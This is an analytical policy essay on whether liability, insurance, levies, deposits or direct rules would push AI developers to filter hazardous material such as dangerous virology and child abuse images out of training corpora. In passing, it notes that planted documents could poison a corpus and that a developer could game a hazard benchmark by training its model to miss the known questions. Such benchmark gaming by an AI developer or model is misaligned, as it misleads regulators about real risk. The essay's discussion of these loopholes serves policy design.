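The best evidence on products disappearing comes from Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Around 1990, many patients sued over faulty jaw implants made by Vitek, a small company. When Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants also alarmed suppliers, and several large ones stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own research on plastics showed no significant decline.

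Patents don't measure safety, and some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. But the episode suggests that Common Crawl and LAION would be among the first to stop publishing data if courts extended liability to everyone who helps build a corpus. Like DuPont, they earn little or nothing from the products made with their material, and they have far less money to defend themselves. If they stopped, large developers could run their own crawlers, while universities and small companies would struggle to replace the data. Congress dealt with the implant problem in 1998 by protecting most suppliers of raw materials and leaving the manufacturers liable.

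Liability doesn't always discourage invention. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore found that US manufacturers with moderate liability costs did more research on their products than those with low costs, but that very high costs reduced research. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patents fell when states limited doctors' liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. As with the liable experts in De Chiara and colleagues' model, this incentive works only if buyers can tell which product is safer.

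Galasso and Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) shows that bad publicity can also redirect research. In late 2009 the press reported that several US hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Makers of radiation equipment then patented more ways to reduce the dose and released more new products than makers of comparable devices. Buyers of language models, however, can't compare training data the way hospitals could compare the doses of competing scanners before buying one.

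## Would insurers demand cleaner data?

Insurers could demand cleaner data, but most have little reason to yet. The AI policies on sale in 2026 mainly protect businesses that build on or use someone else's model, and some exclude failures at the company that supplied it. A developer's own insurer would have more reason to ask about its training data, especially if the law made developers buy insurance against disasters.

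### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer that will have to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful customers less, make certain precautions a condition of cover, send inspectors, or refuse to insure a company. Insurers also pay for research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of US car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash. An insurer covering AI developers could require them to filter dangerous biology out of their training data, or charge them more if they don't.

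But insurance can also make customers careless, because someone else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example of frequent, moderate harms, the developer has to pay for one harm in ten. Without a filter, it expects to pay $20 million a year. A basic filter costs $3 million and halves those payments. The table leaves out the insurer's own costs and profit.

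| Insurance | Developer's yearly cost without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $13 million |
| Full cover, same premium either way | $20 million | $23 million |
| Full cover, lower premium for filtering | $20 million | $13 million |
| Same premium either way, but the developer pays 40% of each claim | $20 million | $19 million |

If insurance covers a developer's claims in full and the premium doesn't depend on whether the developer filters its training data, the developer no longer has a reason to filter. It has a reason again if the insurer rewards filtering, or if the developer has to pay more than 30% of each claim itself.

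Any pressure from insurers depends on liability. The Institute for Law & AI published comments to California's policy group arguing that insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause unless victims can sue them. The comments give their writers' views, not the institute's. If the law gives victims of a data leak no claim against the developer, the developer's insurer has nothing to pay and so no reason to care whether the training data contains private records.

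### Trout's case for compulsory cover

In a paper, Cristian Trout asks what keeps companies from taking enough care, and then whether an insurer could fix the problem without creating more moral hazard than it removes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells insurance for AI and could gain business if governments made it compulsory, though the company didn't fund the paper.

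The best-known problem is that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does. Trout expected this to matter most for AI, but found that it didn't. Private insurers could offer one company at most about $20 billion of cover, and the largest developers could pay that much themselves. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion epidemic and a developer with $100 billion, $20 billion of insurance would raise the share of losses that victims could collect from 10% to 12%.

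Trout thinks insurers could do more about other problems:

- Each developer would like its rivals to pay for safety research. An insurer that covers the whole industry would benefit from that research through fewer claims.
- Developers racing for customers neglect precautions that don't help them win. An insurer doesn't mind which of its customers wins.
- One company's disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, but each company bears only part of that loss.
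- People tend to treat very small risks as zero, and founders of startups tend to be optimists. The company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

These problems are worst for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Companies learn about frequent defects from customer complaints, but they can go for years without any warning of a disaster that would kill strangers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. According to Trout, cover seems to have reduced the risk of large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but to have had a weak or even harmful effect on small, frequent pollution. The argument applies well to dangerous virology in a corpus but poorly to abusive language.

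Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement. Only the few most advanced developers would have to buy cover, and it would insure a short list of catastrophes up to a limit of about $2 billion or more. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, which they normally do. Developers couldn't use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would have no reason to challenge the parent's decisions. Trout expects a broader requirement with low limits to achieve little, since insurers would spread their attention over many small policies and wait to learn the risks from claims.

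Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to write policies much above $500 million. Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't form one. A mutual's owners gain directly from fewer claims, and they know the technology better than an outside insurer does.

### Would a premium pay for the filter?

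Trout doesn't discuss filtering a corpus, but the virology example suggests what the proposal might do. The filter costs the developer $20.5 million, mostly in lost sales, and halves a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic. A fair premium for $2 billion of cover against that chance would be $200,000. Even if the insurer halved the premium in return for filtering, the developer would save only $100,000.

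Insurers charge far more than that for risks they don't understand. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At the same rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If a quarter of that premium were for biological risk, and the insurer halved that part for a developer that filtered its data, filtering would save $15 million to $25 million a year, which might just pay for the filter. This incentive comes largely from the insurer's uncertainty, so it would shrink as the insurer learned more. It would also shrink if a mutual insurer returned its surplus to its members.

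Making the filter a condition of cover could work better than offering a discount for it. Trout accepts that accurate premiums alone wouldn't slow a race, because each company would face the same choice as before. An insurer that covered both rivals in the earlier example could require both to filter, which would leave each better off than if neither did. A developer outside the scheme, perhaps a foreign company with an open-weight model, could still leave the virology in its training data and take some of their customers.

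A single insurer covering the whole industry could also have a reason to oppose filtering. Under negligence law, a company usually escapes liability by doing what careful companies in its industry do. Trout points out that the insurer might therefore want that standard to stay low. If filtering became normal practice, victims would find it easier to sue every policyholder that didn't do it. Strict liability removes this problem, since the insurer pays for the harm whether or not filtering is normal practice.

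### The lesson from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff are much more pessimistic in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). They studied cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, and concluded that insurers had done little to make their customers safer.

Companies kept most attacks secret, so insurers lacked the data to predict them. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important details about how customers had set up their defences. They hesitated to inspect more closely because customers could switch to a less demanding competitor. Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have, because the lawyers they provided sometimes kept information about safeguards out of the record in case somebody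 sued.

The same thing could easily happen with training data. Developers keep their corpora secret, and the victim of an attack may never learn that the attacker used AI. An insurer's lawyer might well advise a developer not to search its corpus, because a list of dangerous pages would be evidence against the developer. That advice would reduce the insurer's expected payouts without reducing the danger.

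Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a more general case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, they argue in part that an insurer may not profit from making a customer safer, because a competitor can then offer that customer a lower premium. They accept that specialized insurers can do better. Their argument counts against a market of many competing insurers, but it partly supports Trout's preference for a single specialized one.

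Trout replies that premiums aren't an insurer's only tool. Cyber insurers have made cover conditional on some precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* says nervous insurers helped make such measures standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers often require them, but say insurers lack good evidence about which work best.

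A questionnaire that only covered whether a developer used a filter would not distinguish the *Deep Ignorance* filter from Anthropic's much weaker one. A rule that developers must filter their data would have the same weakness.

Trout also points out that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks hit companies around the world, US insurers' claims came to only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout concedes that this is weak evidence that each customer paid the right price. Insurers can profit from AI developers as a group without giving any of them a reason to clean its data.

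### The precedent of nuclear power

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for Trout's plan. In the 1950s, US electricity companies didn't want to build reactors without insurance, and insurers had almost no accidents to base a price on. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy cover, directed victims' claims to them, and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to provide the cover.

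In 1975 Congress added a layer of coverage that the operators share, and it gradually replaced most of the government's promise. Since January 2024, each plant site has had to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large US reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge. There are about 95 of these reactors, so the two layers total roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate victims for anything more. The $16 billion would cover less than 2% of the damage from a $1 trillion epidemic.

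The insurers' pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it considers riskier. Trout reports that the surcharges broadly match the findings of the government's safety regulator. According to a 1981 study, the premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer. Some of their success may have been caution, since insurers usually add a margin for uncertainty.

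Earlier inspections didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Only after the accident did the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, and a mutual insurer called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the mutual's cover, and the mutual uses the inspection results to set premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that mutuals, backed by the regulator's power to withdraw licences, are better than ordinary insurers at getting competitors to police one another.

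The comparison is weaker for harm to outsiders. The nuclear mutual mainly insures the operators' own plants and the income they lose when a reactor stops. An operator whose reactor melts down loses something worth billions of dollars, so it already has a strong reason to be careful. A developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic still has the model, so a mutual for AI developers would have to work without that incentive.

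### Making developers pay for a rival's disaster

Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed shared residual liability for AI. If a developer caused a disaster and couldn't pay for all of it, the rest of the industry would owe the remainder. Suppose one developer did $30 billion of harm and could pay only $10 billion. If four others split the rest equally, each would owe $5 billion. Each developer would therefore have a reason to find out whether its rivals had removed dangerous material from their data.

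That reason might not be strong enough to make the developers monitor each other. Each of the four would do all the work of monitoring a careless rival but get only a quarter of the savings. It would also need to see the rival's corpus, which is a closely guarded secret. Trout doubts that a bill after a disaster is enough to make companies cooperate, because nuclear operators had shared such a layer since 1975 but formed their mutual only after Three Mile Island. Premiums paid in advance would make the risk harder to ignore, and the developers might show their data to a mutual's inspectors even if they wouldn't show it to each other.

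### What insurers offered in 2026

Many insurers have responded to AI by trying to avoid covering it. From January 2026, the organization that writes much of the standard wording for US policies let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a press report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage by April. The paper calls this "regulating by withdrawal". A blanket exclusion applies whether or not a developer filters its training data, so it gives developers no reason to filter.

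Many policies still don't mention AI and may cover it by accident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. Their co-authors include people from insurance companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Insurers haven't priced the risk in these policies, and many haven't asked their customers about it.

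A few specialist insurers sell cover for AI risks such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. The policies are expensive and often narrow, and their limits of up to $50 million are far lower than the largest businesses want.

Insurers worry most about many customers suffering a loss at once. Three suppliers account for over 80% of the models that businesses use, so one defect could bring thousands of claims. To avoid this, Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary AI policies exclude losses caused by a failure in the supplier's model. But a hazard that a model learned from its training data would reach all of the model's users. The exclusion might therefore remove from coverage the losses that would make an insurer care about the training data.

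The same report outlines layered insurance for catastrophes. Private insurers would provide the first layer. A mutual owned by developers and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens, could add more. According to the report, private markets would probably struggle with losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, and governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger.

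This tower is still hypothetical, and its effect on training data would depend on how each layer is priced. Trout notes that the US government's schemes for nuclear and terrorism risk charged roughly flat rates, so careful customers paid no less for that part of their cover. If the top layer of an AI tower were priced the same way, a developer would pay no more for that layer if it left dangerous virology in its training data.

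### Does anyone ask what was in the corpus?

Some published standards cover training data, but insurers' own guidance concentrates on testing and deployment. Trout and colleagues compare four standards that an insurer might use. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published a supplement to one of them, which suggests checking training data for private information, violent or extremist material and information about weapons. Those checks are close to what an insurer would need, but NIST's advice is voluntary. Another of the four, ISO 42001, has controls for recording where data came from and setting requirements for their quality, but a developer could meet both with a well-documented archive of dangerous papers.

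The standard most directly linked to insurance is AIUC-1, published by Trout's employer. It requires companies to pass regular performance tests and use specific safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers against its sources. But it has no controls for the company that supplied the underlying model. A business could therefore earn the certificate without anyone examining that model's training data.

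The report also lists what an insurer should ask before offering cover. Most of the questions concern how the system works in use, such as whether it can act without approval, who oversees it and what happens when it fails. One concerns the "integrity of training data provenance and pipeline". The list is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that any insurers ask about this. Checking integrity might reveal planted documents, but hazardous virology papers would pass if they were genuine and came from a reputable publisher.

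Even an insurer that covered the developer itself might not care how the developer made the model safe. The report recommends basing premiums partly on performance tests. A developer could improve its results by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and if that worked, the insurer would have no reason to insist on filtering the data as well. Refusal training works less well for open-weight models, so an insurer that had to pay for harm done with altered copies would have the strongest reason to ask about the training data. That insurer would also have one of the hardest risks to price, since it couldn't count the copies, and claims might arrive years after the developer had chosen the data.

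Insurers might ask about training data sooner because of copyright. Some specialist policies cover infringement, which gives their insurers a reason to ask whether a developer had permission to use its text. But as with the lawsuits over pirated books, the answers might change who gets paid without removing any dangerous material from the data.

Checking training data for hazards needn't be expensive. Running a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* over Beam's corpus would cost about 0.1% of a $120 million premium. The developer could run the scan on its own computers and show the insurer only the results. The insurer would still have to decide how much a good result was worth. It has almost no claims to learn from, and developers have published too little about their filters for it to compare models trained on filtered data with models trained on unfiltered data.

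## Could a levy be aimed at hazardous data?

A levy avoids two problems that weaken liability and insurance. The government can collect it without tracing any harm to a model, and collects it before a disaster, so it matters less that the developer couldn't pay for the disaster. In the earlier virology example, a levy equal to the expected harm would be $100 million, or $50 million if the developer filtered its data. Filtering would cost the developer $20.5 million and save it $50 million, whereas under liability it saved only $5 million.

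A corrective levy, meaning one intended to change behaviour, works only if the developer owes less after cleaning its data than before. Faivre and Cen (2026) similarly argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that the base of a corrective tax, the quantity it counts, should be something the payer can still reduce. A charge on a corpus that a developer has already used can therefore raise money, but it comes too late to change that corpus.

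Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to help the people harmed, and to pay for government oversight. A levy can do the last two well without discouraging harm. The goals also conflict. Parsons (2025) points out in *Defining the goal of a data tax* that a corrective tax that works shrinks its own base, so a government that depends on the revenue has a reason to hope that developers don't clean up their data.

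### Five things a levy could count

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and spends $100 million on computing to train a model. The training corpus contains 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. At the speed of the *Deep Ignorance* run, filtering that corpus for dangerous biology would take about 79,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $200,000. The filter removes 1% of the tokens, and the developer doesn't replace them.

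The table shows what the developer would owe under five levies, with rates chosen only for illustration. The last row uses two scores from the harder biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, where the unfiltered model scored 11.3 points above guessing and a filtered one scored 0.7 points above.

| Levy base | Rate | Owed before filtering | Owed after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5% | $500 million | $500 million |
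| Computing power | 5% of training cost | $5 million | $4.96 million |
| Tokens ingested | $1 per million | $15 million | $14.85 million |
| Tokens not screened to a standard | $1 per million | $15 million | $0 |
| Measured hazard of the finished model | $1 million per point above guessing | $11.3 million | $0.7 million |

The revenue levy raises by far the most money but does nothing to improve the data. If filtering lost the developer $20 million in sales, the levy would fall by $1 million, but it would fall by the same amount if the developer lost those sales to a rival. Faivre and Cen similarly think that taxing AI profits may do little to change data practices.

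A discount for filtering would fix this. Cutting the rate from 5% to 4% for a filtered corpus would save the developer $100 million a year. But a startup with $10 million in revenue would save only $100,000, and its model might be just as dangerous.

Computing power is a slightly better base for a levy in theory, because training on 1% fewer tokens uses about 1% less computing power. But running the filter also uses computing power, which adds $10,000 to the bill. If the developer replaced the deleted pages with other text, it would owe slightly more in levy after cleaning its data than before.

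A levy on all the tokens a developer takes in has some precedents in proposals to tax personal data. AIER, an American economic research institute, describes one that would charge by the gigabyte. A charge based on volume ignores how dangerous the data is. The 15 trillion tokens would take up about 60,000 gigabytes, so a developer would owe the same for them as for 60 million one-megabyte photographs. The developer could also save the same $150,000 by dropping any 1% of its corpus, so it would start with the lowest-quality pages. Selecting text for quality did little to reduce the share of toxic pages in FineWeb, so there is no reason to expect this levy to reduce it more.

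The last two bases do reward cleaning. A levy based on tests of the finished model would also reward a better filter more. Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge lowered its model's score from 8.7 points above guessing to 5.8. At the rate in the table, that would save the developer $2.9 million, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter would save $10.6 million. A charge on unscreened tokens would treat the two filters alike unless the official standard ruled one of them out.

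But a developer could also lower its score by training the model to refuse, without changing the data. Before testing an open-weight model, the tester could try to undo the refusal training, as an attacker would. The *Deep Ignorance* models held up well against that kind of retraining, so their developer would keep most of the saving. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may learn to pass an official benchmark while changing little about the risk. For example, a developer that knew the questions could train its model to get them wrong.

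### How high would the charge have to be?

Screening the corpus becomes worthwhile once the charge on unscreened tokens exceeds the full cost of screening. If the only cost is $200,000 to run a ready-made filter, a charge of 1.4 cents per million tokens is enough. Labelling examples of a dozen hazards would cost another $2.4 million and raise the threshold to about 17 cents. If the developer also expects to lose $20 million in profit from biotechnology companies, the charge has to exceed $1.50.

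The lowest of these figures gives some support to the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar's idea of taxing data collection. *Data Pollution* (Ben-Shahar, 2018) compares the personal data that companies collect to the fuel that factories burn. The harm reaches people who never handed over any data, as when a campaign uses Facebook profiles to distort an election. Ben-Shahar admits that nobody can measure this harm well, but would still start with a small tax because companies currently have no reason to limit what they collect.

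A tax of 2 cents per million tokens on a training corpus would cost the developer $300,000, which is $100,000 more than running the filter. Its managers might not reorganize anything to save that amount. A small levy might lead a developer that was already considering filtering to do it, but it would do nothing about a hazard that customers pay for.

A higher charge could still leave the hazardous text unscreened, because the developer can choose which parts of the corpus to screen. At $2 per million tokens, screening the whole corpus would cost $22.6 million, including the lost profit, compared with $30 million for leaving it all unscreened. But the biotechnology companies care about only a small part of the text. If scientific papers make up 1% of the corpus, the developer can screen everything else and pay $300,000 to leave the papers alone. It would then keep both the customers and the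 dangerous virology, while nearly all of its corpus would count as clean.

The government could close this gap by treating the whole corpus as unscreened if any part of it is. It could also charge more for riskier text, but the rate for scientific papers would have to exceed $130 per million tokens to outweigh the $20 million. Ben-Shahar suggests similar rates for personal data, depending on how sensitive the data are and why the company wants them. A hospital would pay less than a gym for collecting health records, and a gym less than a social network. By the same logic, a developer could pay less for virology papers in a model that only vetted laboratories can use.

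The standard would also have to require removal. Otherwise a developer could screen its corpus, find the dangerous pages, keep them and owe nothing.

### Harm that rises quickly and then levels off

A levy on each unscreened token, or on each hazardous page left after screening, grows in proportion to their number, but the harm may not. In the experiment with image models, the first unsafe pictures in the corpus did much more damage than later ones. The table assumes that each extra percentage point of unsafe outputs does $1 million of harm, and compares that harm with two possible levies on the unsafe share of the corpus.

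| Unsafe share of corpus | Extra harm | Levy at $1 million per point | Levy at $3.3 million per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | $4.0 million | $1.2 million | $4.0 million |
| 5% | $8.9 million | $5.0 million | $16.5 million |
| 9.6% | $9.8 million | $9.6 million | $31.7 million |

The lower rate is about right for the dirtiest corpus as a whole, but it would lead developers to stop cleaning too early. If removing the last 1.2% costs $3 million, a developer won't do it to save $1.2 million in levy, even though it would prevent $4.0 million of harm. The higher rate would make that removal worthwhile, but it could also lead developers to spend too much on partial cleaning. One that could get from 9.6% to 5% but no further would spend up to $15 million to prevent $900,000 of harm.

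A levy that followed the second column would avoid both mistakes. It would charge the most for the first unsafe images and less for each further one. Ben-Shahar, by contrast, suggests that the tax on each extra piece of personal data might rise as a company's database grows. That could be right for personal data, because a large database reveals more than several small ones. A regulator can therefore infer little about the right rate for one hazard from the rate for another.

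The mismatch may also be smaller in practice, because the harm rose more linearly after the researchers had tuned the image models. Planted documents cause a different problem, because a developer could add clean text to lower their share of the corpus, which would reduce the developer's bill, but the attack would probably still work.

### A charge or a limit?

The government could instead limit how much hazardous material a corpus may contain. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared regulating by price, as a levy does, with regulating by quantity, as a limit does. If the government knew every cost and benefit, it could get the same result from either one. The results differ when it has to decide without knowing what compliance will cost. Weitzman also rejected the common view that setting the right price takes less information than setting the right quantity.

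Suppose a corpus contains 100 batches of hazardous pages. If cleaning is cheap, removing the first batch costs $10,000, the second $20,000, and so on. If cleaning is expensive, each batch costs $400,000 more than that. The government thinks the two cases are equally likely, and can either charge the developer $700,000 for each batch left in or order it to remove 50.

Under the charge, the developer removes 70 batches if cleaning is cheap and 30 if it is expensive. Under the order, it removes 50 either way. The table shows how much society loses on average compared with the best possible choice.

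| Harm prevented by each batch removed | Average loss with the charge | Average loss with the order |
|---|---|---|
| $700,000, however many the developer has removed | $0 | $2.0 million |
| $1.68 million for the first, then $20,000 less for each one after it | $2.7 million | $0.7 million |

In the first row, cleaning more makes sense when cleaning is cheap, and the charge gets the developer to do so. In the second row, the first few dozen batches matter a great deal and the later ones much less, so stopping at 30 is a serious mistake and going on to 70 is wasteful.

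Weitzman's rule can be written as a formula when the cost and the harm prevented each change by a constant amount from one batch to the next, as they do here. Let c be how much the cost rises per batch, b how much the harm prevented falls, and u the typical error in the cost estimate. The charge is then better than the order by u² × (c − b) / (2c²). With u at $200,000 and c at $10,000, the charge is $2 million better if b is zero and $2 million worse if b is $20,000.

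b measures how quickly the harm changes, not how large it is, so a limit is not always better for a catastrophe. Weitzman's example of harm that changes quickly is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. If the government offered a price per flight, it might get too few planes, which would be disastrous, or far too many. Dangerous knowledge would resemble this if a model learned a subject only once the subject's share of the corpus passed a known threshold. The documents near the threshold would account for almost all the harm, and a charge set slightly too low could let the developer cross it.

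Nobody knows where such a threshold would be for virology. Suppose it is equally likely to be at any document from the first to the thousandth. Each document then has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing it, so each adds the same expected harm, and the formula favours a charge. Weitzman's argument supports a strict limit only if researchers can estimate where the threshold is.

A more practical argument for a yes-or-no standard is that compliance is easier to check. Weitzman notes that pollution from an open-pit mine seeps into the ground, where it is hard to measure, while an inspector can fairly easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Prices work poorly in that situation. Similarly, a regulator could more easily check that a developer ran an approved filter than count the dangerous pages that remained. This also favours charging for unscreened tokens rather than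 hazardous ones.

Governments sometimes limit pollution by issuing permits that companies can trade. Ben-Shahar doubts this would work for personal data, because the danger comes from combining different kinds of data and trading would let one company collect them all. Permits to train on dangerous biology papers would have a similar problem. Ten developers that each trained on a few of these papers might do little harm, but a single developer that bought all the permits could train the model the limit was meant to prevent.

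### Levies that would pay authors

European debates about charging AI developers have often focused on copyright rather than hazardous data. In *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, Peukert (2025) favours a statutory licence. Developers could train on any work without asking permission, but they would pay a royalty set by an independent authority out of their revenue.

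Peukert worries that people will create less if AI companies use their work without paying. Uploads to the photo site Unsplash fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI training. Peukert's model therefore gives the value of AI to its users as A = σ^γ × D × μ^m. D is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. μ measures whether enough new works appear to replace outdated ones, and equals 1 when they do. The exponents γ and m determine how much unavailable and outdated works matter.

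A higher royalty encourages new work but also makes AI more expensive. The best royalty in the model is the smallest one that keeps μ at 1. Using example figures, Peukert estimates that this royalty would give society benefits of $98.8 billion a year, compared with $84.6 billion if authors and developers negotiate licences with equal bargaining power and $79.8 billion if developers can use everything for free. Peukert stresses that these numbers illustrate the model and aren't policy advice. He calls the best royalty modest, and it is small compared with the $96.7 billion that users gain, but authors get $2.2 billion, almost as much as the $2.3 billion that the AI companies keep.

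Nothing in the formula represents harm. A page about growing a dangerous bacterium adds to D like any other page, and removing it has the same effect as lowering σ. In this model, filtering can only reduce the value of AI. If γ were 2, a filter that removed 1% of the works would reduce that value by about 2%. The royalty rate doesn't depend on filtering, so the statutory licence fails the test in the same way as the 5% revenue levy.

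The European Parliament instead opposed giving developers a global licence for training "in exchange for a flat-rate payment" in its non-binding resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). It preferred voluntary licences, with rights holders free to refuse or to set their own price. It also asked the European Commission to look for a way of paying quickly for past uses where no licensing market had developed, which may be why some summaries describe the resolution as a call for a flat levy. The draft of June 2025 is another likely source of confusion. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026) describes the opposition to a flat-rate licence as a significant change from that draft.

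Open Future, a European think tank, doubts that voluntary licences will pay anyone but the largest rights holders. It prefers a levy on revenue from AI services, with some of the money going to public AI infrastructure. In its view, one advantage is that the levy wouldn't require a detailed list of what each model was trained on. That would be a drawback for anyone worried about hazards, because they could use such a list to start looking for them.

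Whichever scheme Europe chose, paying authors could leave the corpus just as dangerous. Ben-Shahar makes the same objection to paying people for their personal data. Such a payment moves money between two parties who produce the pollution together, and gives neither a reason to produce less.

### How developers could avoid the charge

Faivre and Cen think almost any definition of AI development will be brittle. If a levy covered only the pretraining corpus, a developer could move its virology papers into midtraining or post-training. If it covered only companies that train models from scratch, a developer could split itself in two, with one firm training a model without the hazardous data and the other training that model further on it. A levy would have to cover every stage of the finished model's training, whoever carried it out.

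**Machine-written text.** Faivre and Cen mention the number of human-written training examples as one basis for compensating creators. If a hazard levy used that count, a developer could avoid it by having another model rewrite the corpus, and the rewritten text could still contain the dangerous facts. Training on a stronger model's answers, known as distillation, could also pass on such facts, even if the new corpus never included the original documents. The levy should therefore also apply to machine-written text, which the developer would have to screen like any other data.

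**Training abroad.** A company can avoid a levy on training by training in another country. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on the use of AI to be harder to escape, because customers are less mobile than data centres. The European Parliament wants EU copyright law to cover any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and wants to keep out models that don't comply. A hazard levy could likewise charge foreign developers when they launch a model in the country. They would have to give evidence about their data, and the levy would do little about an open-weight model that people could download from elsewhere.

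A developer that pays for the harm but can't charge for all the benefit might delete too much data, as it might under strict liability. If the standard accepted both the keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* and the more precise version with a classifier, the developer would often choose the keyword filter because it is cheaper to run. Ben-Shahar would reduce a data tax to account for benefits to outsiders, though he notes that companies can already charge for many of them.

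A levy could also discourage the research that regulators need to set it. At $1 per million tokens, the levy on the unfiltered comparison model in *Deep Ignorance* would have been $550,000, more than the researchers' entire computing contract for training. An exemption for research would solve this, but it would give companies a reason to call their work research.

A levy is the wrong tool for some hazards, even if nobody can avoid paying it. Faivre and Cen argue that charging companies for violating people's rights, such as through discrimination or loss of privacy, suggests that some violations are acceptable if the company pays. This objection is much stronger for sexual images of children, which no government should tolerate for a fee.

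### A deposit that the developer earns back

A tax office can check a company's revenue or computing bills more easily than the contents of its training data. But a levy on revenue or computing would do little to reward developers for using cleaner data. A refundable deposit could get around this by charging developers based on their revenue or computing and refunding them based on how clean their data is.

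Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, suggest a deposit scheme for AI safety. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. Their precedent is the deposit on drinks bottles in Michigan, where people were returning 95% of bottles a year after the scheme began.

As they describe it, the deposit would work much like liability, except that the government would already hold the money. The deposit would do little about rare disasters. If a developer left a deposit of $1 billion, halving a 1 in 10,000 chance of an epidemic would save it an expected $50,000, far less than the $20.5 million cost of the virology filter. The developer would also get its money back if its model had caused harm that nobody had traced, or harm that appeared only after the period had ended.

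The bottle scheme is more useful as a model if the refund depends on cleaning the data. A shop refunds the deposit when someone brings back the bottle, and nobody has to catch the people who litter. A developer could pay a deposit of 25% of its training cost, or $25 million in the example above, and recover it by proving that it had screened its whole corpus. Screening costs $22.6 million including the lost profit, so the developer would lose slightly less money by screening than by forfeiting the deposit. To get the refund, it would also have to prove that any papers it had moved into another stage of training were clean, along with any text bought from a company that wouldn't explain where the text came from. A developer that wanted to keep its corpus secret could do so by giving up the deposit.

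The regulator would still need a way to confirm that the corpus it inspected was the one the developer had used. It could hold back part of the refund until independent testers had tried to extract dangerous knowledge from the finished model. For an open-weight model, they should do this before release, because the developer can't recall the copies if the model fails the test.

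## Would direct rules, disclosure or subsidies work better?

Instead of charging developers for harm, a government could tell them what to remove, make them describe their training data, or pay for the tools to clean it. Direct rules work better than liability for illegal images and the most dangerous technical knowledge. But the rules in force at the end of 2026 mostly require developers to describe their data and contain little about removing any of it.

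### When a rule beats a lawsuit

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. The first is who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than the government, liability works better, because each company can choose its own precautions. Regulation works better if companies couldn't pay for the harm they might do, or if they would probably never face a lawsuit. The last test is what each system costs to run, which favors liability because courts act only after someone is hurt, while inspectors have to check careful companies too.

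| Test | Sexual images of children | Private data | Dangerous technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more? | Child-protection groups and police | Mostly the developer | Governments know the threats, developers know the models |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually, if it is large | Usually, if it is large | Not for an epidemic |
| Is a lawsuit likely? | Seldom | Seldom | Only if someone traces the attack |
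| Which is cheaper to run? | A rule | A rule, if claims are small and numerous | Liability, because attacks are rare |

The case for a rule is clearest for images of child abuse. Developers can't lawfully collect such images to search with, so they depend on lists of image fingerprints compiled by others. Checking a corpus against a list is inexpensive. US law requires online services to report these images when they find them, but not to look for them. Requiring developers to scan every corpus before training would fill this gap in the law.

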